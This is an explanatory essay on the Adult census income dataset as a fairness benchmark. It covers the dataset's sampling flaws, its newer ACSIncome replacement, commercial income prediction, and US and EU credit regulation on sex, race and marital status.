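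*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses Adult to test a method for finding bias in software that screens job applicants. It treats an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. But Adult contains no hiring decisions, and an income of $40,000 is weak evidence of whether someone deserved an interview. The test can show that the method detects a gap already known to be in the data, but not how well it would detect discrimination by an employer.

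There is also direct evidence that results depend on the dataset. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) paired 44 tabular datasets with the protected attributes they contain, which gave 136 test cases. On each case they ran seven fairness corrections and an uncorrected logistic regression, with five random splits of the data, or 5,440 models in total. The corrections included Zemel and colleagues' representations, a version of the reductions method and Hardt and colleagues' separate cut-offs. Many of the corrections changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01, and none was consistently the best.

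The researchers then trained random forests to predict how much each correction would help, using only the dataset's properties. For equalized odds, the most influential property was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. Adult is unusual in this respect because it has "Husband" and "Wife" values and because it leaves out most of the original survey's working wives, which makes marriage a much stronger sign of being male than it was in that survey. A correction's rank on Adult may therefore depend partly on how Becker selected the rows.

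### The case for keeping it

Adult still has advantages as a test dataset. It comes from a well-run government survey and includes the protected attributes that fairness research needs. Ding and colleagues contrast the Census Bureau's methods with those behind some well-known machine learning datasets, whose makers collected data haphazardly, often without consent, and relied on poorly paid workers. Fabris and colleagues add that using a standard dataset assures readers that researchers did not invent data to suit their algorithm. Grazioso and colleagues chose real data because artificial data cannot show how models behave in natural conditions.

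The strongest argument for using Adult is that hundreds of papers already have, which makes it easier to judge a new fairness correction against older ones tested on the same data. Adult is also convenient because the main fairness toolkits include it as an example.

The file was still widely used in 2026. In November, Grazioso and colleagues described it as arguably the most studied benchmark dataset in machine learning. In October, *FairSplit* (2026) used it alongside COMPAS and several collections of face photographs. That month, *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) used it to study tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables and can then classify the rows of a new one. The paper defines groups by combining marital status, race and sex, so its test includes Adult's three best-known skews.

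*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) tested one method on newer census data and on 12 tasks from older benchmarks, including Adult. On the older tasks, the method reduced three fairness gaps by 39% to 50% compared with a leading model of the same type, but lowered accuracy by about 5%. These results were stronger than those on the newer census data, which a researcher using only the older benchmarks could not have noticed.

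Results on Adult are also harder to compare than they look, because researchers rarely use the same version of the dataset. Some keep all the rows and others drop the incomplete ones, while *Where to Intervene?* reports 47,621 people, which matches neither version. Grazioso and colleagues replaced the yes/no label with three classes that combine income and education. Researchers also differ in how they split the data, which columns they drop and whether they merge race categories. Accuracy figures from two papers may therefore cover different sets of people and different prediction tasks.

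Given these arguments, Adult is reasonable for checking that a program works and for repeating an earlier experiment on the same rows and columns, but results on it are poor evidence that one correction is generally better than another. Nepomuceno and Petrillo, who found Adult in half of the software studies they mapped, also recommend testing on data from several fields.

### What a newer file can and cannot repair

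Ding and colleagues built their replacement for Adult, ACSIncome, from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. ACSIncome is one of five prediction tasks in their Folktables software. The others concern health insurance, employment, moving house and travel time to work. *ACSIncome*, a guide from the fairness toolkit Fairlearn, lists the columns of the 2018 version.

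| | Adult | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Survey year | 1994 | 2018 |
| Income | Adjusted gross income, probably a couple's total for many husbands | Each person's own total income |
| Income line | Fixed at $50,000 | Any amount the user chooses |
| Share above $50,000 | 24% | 37% |
| Occupations | 14 | More than 500 |
| Race categories | 5 | 9 |
| Married partner of the householder | "Husband" or "Wife" | "Husband or wife" |

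Fairlearn lists ACSIncome's main improvements as its larger size, newer data and adjustable income threshold, but the definition of income may be just as important. Much like Becker's rule, ACSIncome keeps people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. But it tests each person's own income, so a working wife stays in the file whoever heads the couple's tax return, and her pay no longer counts toward her husband's label. The relationship column alone also no longer reveals anyone's sex.

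The gap in true positive rate between Black and white people was larger on the newer file, ACSIncome, at 14.8 percentage points, than on IPUMS Adult, at 11.5. The model found a larger share of the high earners in both groups on ACSIncome, but the increase was greater for white people.

The two files differ in their columns, their definition of income and the share of people above the $50,000 line, so that comparison does not show that inequality grew or that extra data made the model less fair. The older figure is also imprecise. If Ding and colleagues tested on about 13,800 people, as they did when they moved the income line, only about 160 were Black high earners. The gap of 11.5 points would then have a margin of error of about 8 points, so a true gap of 14.8 points would not be surprising.

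A larger file can reduce this kind of imprecision. ACSIncome has 34 times as many records as Adult, which makes margins of error nearly six times smaller for a group with the same share of the file. The 126 women of "Other" race in Adult's complete records would correspond to about 4,600 people. Researchers could measure gaps for combined groups that are too small to assess in Adult.

The new file also records where people live, which Adult does not. Ding and colleagues used this information to compare a single national model with separate models for each state. In their results, the parity gap is the share of white people predicted to have high income minus the share of Black people predicted to have high income.

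| Correction | National: accuracy | National: parity gap in points | By state: accuracy | By state: parity gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Separate cut-offs closed nearly the whole gap but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Learned fair representations, the method that made Adult popular, lowered accuracy slightly more and barely narrowed the gap, although different settings might have improved the result. These are national averages, and the accuracy lost with separate cut-offs ranged from less than one point in some states to nearly five in others. A model that achieved parity in one state could also fail to achieve it in another.

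The year of the data mattered less than the place it came from. Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each year to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a correction. Because the survey is annual, researchers can extend such tests to later years. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) used 2013 data for training and ten later surveys, from 2014 to 2024, to study predictions of employment. It skipped 2020, when the Census Bureau did not release its standard one-year estimates.

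A larger survey does not remove the differences in base rates that lead to unequal error rates. Size alone also cannot resolve the conflict between two kinds of representative sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, distinguish a "miniature", which has the same proportions as the population, from "coverage", which includes enough variety to represent every relevant group. A miniature of the United States contains few American Indian people, so errors on them count for little when a model is trained to make the fewest errors overall. Giving them more weight would help the model learn about them, but the data would no longer match the population's proportions.

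The flexibility of ACSIncome is also a drawback, because researchers already use the name for different tasks. *Where to Intervene?* sets the income threshold at the median of $38,000 instead of $50,000. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the people in the dataset as aged 18 or over, while Ding and colleagues include 17-year-olds. If such differences accumulate, ACSIncome will lose the comparability that is Adult's main advantage.

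Every version of the data covers only the United States, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and the task is as contrived as before. Consent is arguably a bigger problem now, because people could refuse the survey behind Adult, but US law requires them to answer the American Community Survey. That requirement also produces a high response rate, which makes the sample more representative.

### Adult as evidence about discrimination

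Salimi and colleagues wrote that Adult should not be used to investigate gender discrimination. The shortage of wives in the data results from the rule that selected the records. They did not make this connection, which strengthens their case.

The verdict is about sex, and the evidence for extending it to race is weaker. The same label and rule also distort comparisons between races, but less directly. Adult probably shows correctly that Black workers were less likely than white workers to have high incomes in 1993, but its estimate of the gap is unreliable.

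ACSIncome avoids the problem with wives, but Ding and colleagues do not offer it for this purpose either. Their datasheet warns that substantive investigations into inequality "should not be based purely on the datasets we provide". They distinguish testing an algorithm on census data from using the data to study society. Their warning applies to the prepared files, not to census data itself, which they describe as often crucial to social scientists. A social scientist can return to the original survey, which has many more variables, and choose the people and weights to suit the question.

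Studies often omit the survey weights. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) predicts Californians' incomes from the 2018 survey without them, and states that its results describe only the unweighted sample. That is acceptable for testing a method, but a study of how much less Black Californians earn would need the weights, because the unweighted sample does not match the state's population.

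Another difficulty is selection, because both Adult and ACSIncome leave out people who did not work during the year. Suppose employers reject 100 qualified women because of their sex, and 40 of them find no other job that year. The data omit those 40, although discrimination harmed them most. The other 60 are included, but their records don't show that an employer rejected them. Neither dataset records years of experience or which employers people applied to, so an unexplained income gap could come from discrimination, these missing factors or both.

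*Causal Humility* (2026) uses Adult to illustrate a related problem. It applies several methods that infer cause and effect from data to look for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income. Given the same rows, different methods can reveal an explanation, hide it or leave it unresolved. The paper also lists causes of income that Adult does not record directly, including inherited wealth, discrimination and exclusion by institutions. It uses the example to argue that analysts should limit their claims. A statement such as "sex has no direct effect on income in Adult" should therefore name the method that produced it, since another method might find an effect.

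### Who estimates people's incomes

Companies do predict incomes, but they use different data. Experian, a credit bureau, sells models that estimate a person's income from their credit records. Experian's *Assess ability to pay with greater confidence* advertises them for choosing whom to market to, checking applicants' stated incomes, and managing existing customers. One model estimates total income, including wages, rent, investments and alimony, and relies on figures from Form 1040, the main US income tax return. The other estimates wages from the W-2 forms that employers issue to workers.

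Experian's *Income Insight and Income Insight W2* says the company developed the models from verified incomes and that a lender can get an estimate instantly without contacting the person. The brochure describes Income Insight as a measure of total household income, but in American Banker's *Experian Offers New Income Model For CARD Act Compliance*, an Experian executive says both models estimate an individual's income. Since couples can file Form 1040 jointly, it can be unclear with a commercial product, as with Adult's label, whether the income is one person's or a household's.

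Regulation encouraged lenders to adopt these tools. The CARD Act of 2009 requires card issuers to consider whether a customer can afford the payments when opening an account or raising a credit limit. According to American Banker's *Issuers Working To Add Income-Estimation Tools To Card-Application Processes*, software developers and credit bureaus offered new income estimates as lenders hurried to meet the rules. Experian introduced the wage model because the Federal Reserve wanted issuers to judge borrowers by individual rather than household income.

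A later rule relaxed this requirement. The 2013 text on govinfo lets issuers count any income that an applicant aged 21 or over can reasonably expect to access, so they can count a spouse's salary for an applicant without a job. A card issuer can therefore have a legitimate reason to predict a couple's joint income, although joint income is the wrong measure for a study of women's pay.

The legal requirement may affect lending less than this history suggests. *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined accounts at five large banks with about half of the US credit card market. It found that the rule was not a binding limit on credit line increases. Lenders' own policies probably determine most of these increases.

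### Sex, race and marital status in credit law

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* lists sex, race, marital status, national origin and age among the attributes that US fair lending law protects. Five of Adult's 14 columns correspond to these, and a sixth, relationship, reveals marital status and often sex. A lender who used all six in a credit model would risk a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender's lawyers would remove marital status among the first, though it is the column that helps Adult's classifiers most.

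Removing the six columns would probably shrink the gap between women and men but not close it, because working hours and occupation also differ by sex. A neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage can create disparate impact, and US lending rules on this have changed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, reports that a rule in force since July 21, 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact.

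According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the rule marks the first time in nearly 50 years that the CFPB has taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

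Lenders still have reasons to measure such gaps. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises them to keep analysing disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. It also advises them to look for proxy discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral variable stands in for a protected one. In the Adult data, for example, the value "Husband" indicates both sex and marital status.

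The rule may not survive in its present form. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes a case in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate it. The center also represents plaintiffs in a second case. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced on October 29 that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups had sued in federal court in Massachusetts, arguing that the changes undermine equal access to credit.

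The European Union regulates prediction systems more than the individual columns of data they use. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. A system that estimates income for lending decisions would probably be high-risk, while one used only to choose who receives an advertisement might not be.

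The EU postponed the start of the obligations for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, both give the new date. Protection against a lender using sex, race or marital status comes from equality law, not from the high-risk category. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names sex and race but not marital status.

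Data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, which includes racial origin but not sex or marital status. A European lender may therefore find it harder to check its model for racial bias than for bias against women. The amendments that postponed the deadline also widened the legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias, which should make audits for racial bias easier.

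### Marketing a premium credit card

The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, used Adult in a realistic scenario about an imagined company that wants to advertise a premium credit card to high earners and trains a first model on the data. CDEI chose Adult because it is free, well known and common in the fairness literature, so readers could compare the results with published ones.

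In its guide, CDEI also says it would recommend that a real company collect newer and more representative data. The Adult data come from the United States in 1994, so they may not describe present-day or British customers. CDEI notes that the file has relatively few records of the people most at risk of unfair treatment. The income threshold needs updating too, since US prices have more than doubled since 1993 and an income of $50,000 no longer suggests a customer for a premium card.

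CDEI then asks whether the company may treat working hours as a legitimate reason for contacting more men than women. If it may, the model should satisfy conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates only among people who work similar hours:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, H = h) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, H = h) for every level of hours h

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the person's sex and H is their weekly hours. In an invented example, the company contacts 40% of people who work more than 40 hours a week and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex.

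| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Work more than 40 hours | 350 | 100 |
| Of these, contacted | 140 | 40 |
| Work 40 hours or less | 650 | 900 |
| Of these, contacted | 65 | 90 |
| Contacted in total | 205 of 1,000 | 130 of 1,000 |

The company satisfies the condition exactly, yet it contacts women at 63% of the rate for men. Whether this is fair depends on why women work fewer hours. CDEI points out that the difference in hours could result from social pressure on women to stay at home and raise children. In that case, the company could satisfy the condition without correcting an inequality that it ought to worry about.

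Training on Adult introduces its own error in this case, because a model that learns from the few wives left in the dataset would rate many married women as high earners. The prediction may still be useful if the card company wants to reach households that can afford the fee, but it will often be far too high if the company wants to know what the woman herself earns.

### Reproducing inequality or revealing it

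Income prediction can carry past inequality into how people are treated in the future. People with high incomes receive better offers, and prediction errors fall more heavily on groups with fewer high earners. Suppose a company mailed an offer only to people whom Ding and colleagues' ACSIncome model predicted to have high incomes. It would miss 48% of the Black people who earned more than $50,000, compared with 34% of the white people who did.

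*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* makes the broader objection that fairness researchers seldom treat poor people as a group to protect, although several human rights instruments forbid discrimination based on property or wealth. Wealth is usually what their models predict, and income prediction on Adult is the most popular task. Simson, Fabris and Kern connect this neglect with a common belief that people's wealth reflects individual merit more than the constraints they face. Researchers can use Adult to test whether a model identifies high-earning women as often as high-earning men, but they rarely ask whether people with low incomes deserve the treatment that follows.

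The argument for using the data is that the same predictions can reveal unfair treatment. The gap of 48% against 34% is visible only because the census file contains both race and income. Lenders often lack such data, and *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* cites well-documented incentives against collecting it. If the census records contain the columns a lender's model needs, an auditor could run the model on them and look for groups whose high earners it misses. Income estimates can also protect customers, for example by warning a lender that someone could not afford a higher credit limit.

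Detecting a gap reduces inequality only if the lender can act on it. One option is to change the model's columns or training so that it misses fewer high earners in the disadvantaged group. Another was the special purpose credit program, which let a lender design credit for people with particular social needs. According to NCLC, the new Regulation B practically eliminates this option for for-profit lenders. A US lender that finds a gap therefore has fewer ways to close it than before July 2026.

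An audit also needs data on the people the model will be used on. Testing a model on Adult shows only how it treats the people in that dataset. A credit card company that wants to know whether it overlooks high-earning Black women would need verified incomes for a sample of its own market, including people it never sent an offer.
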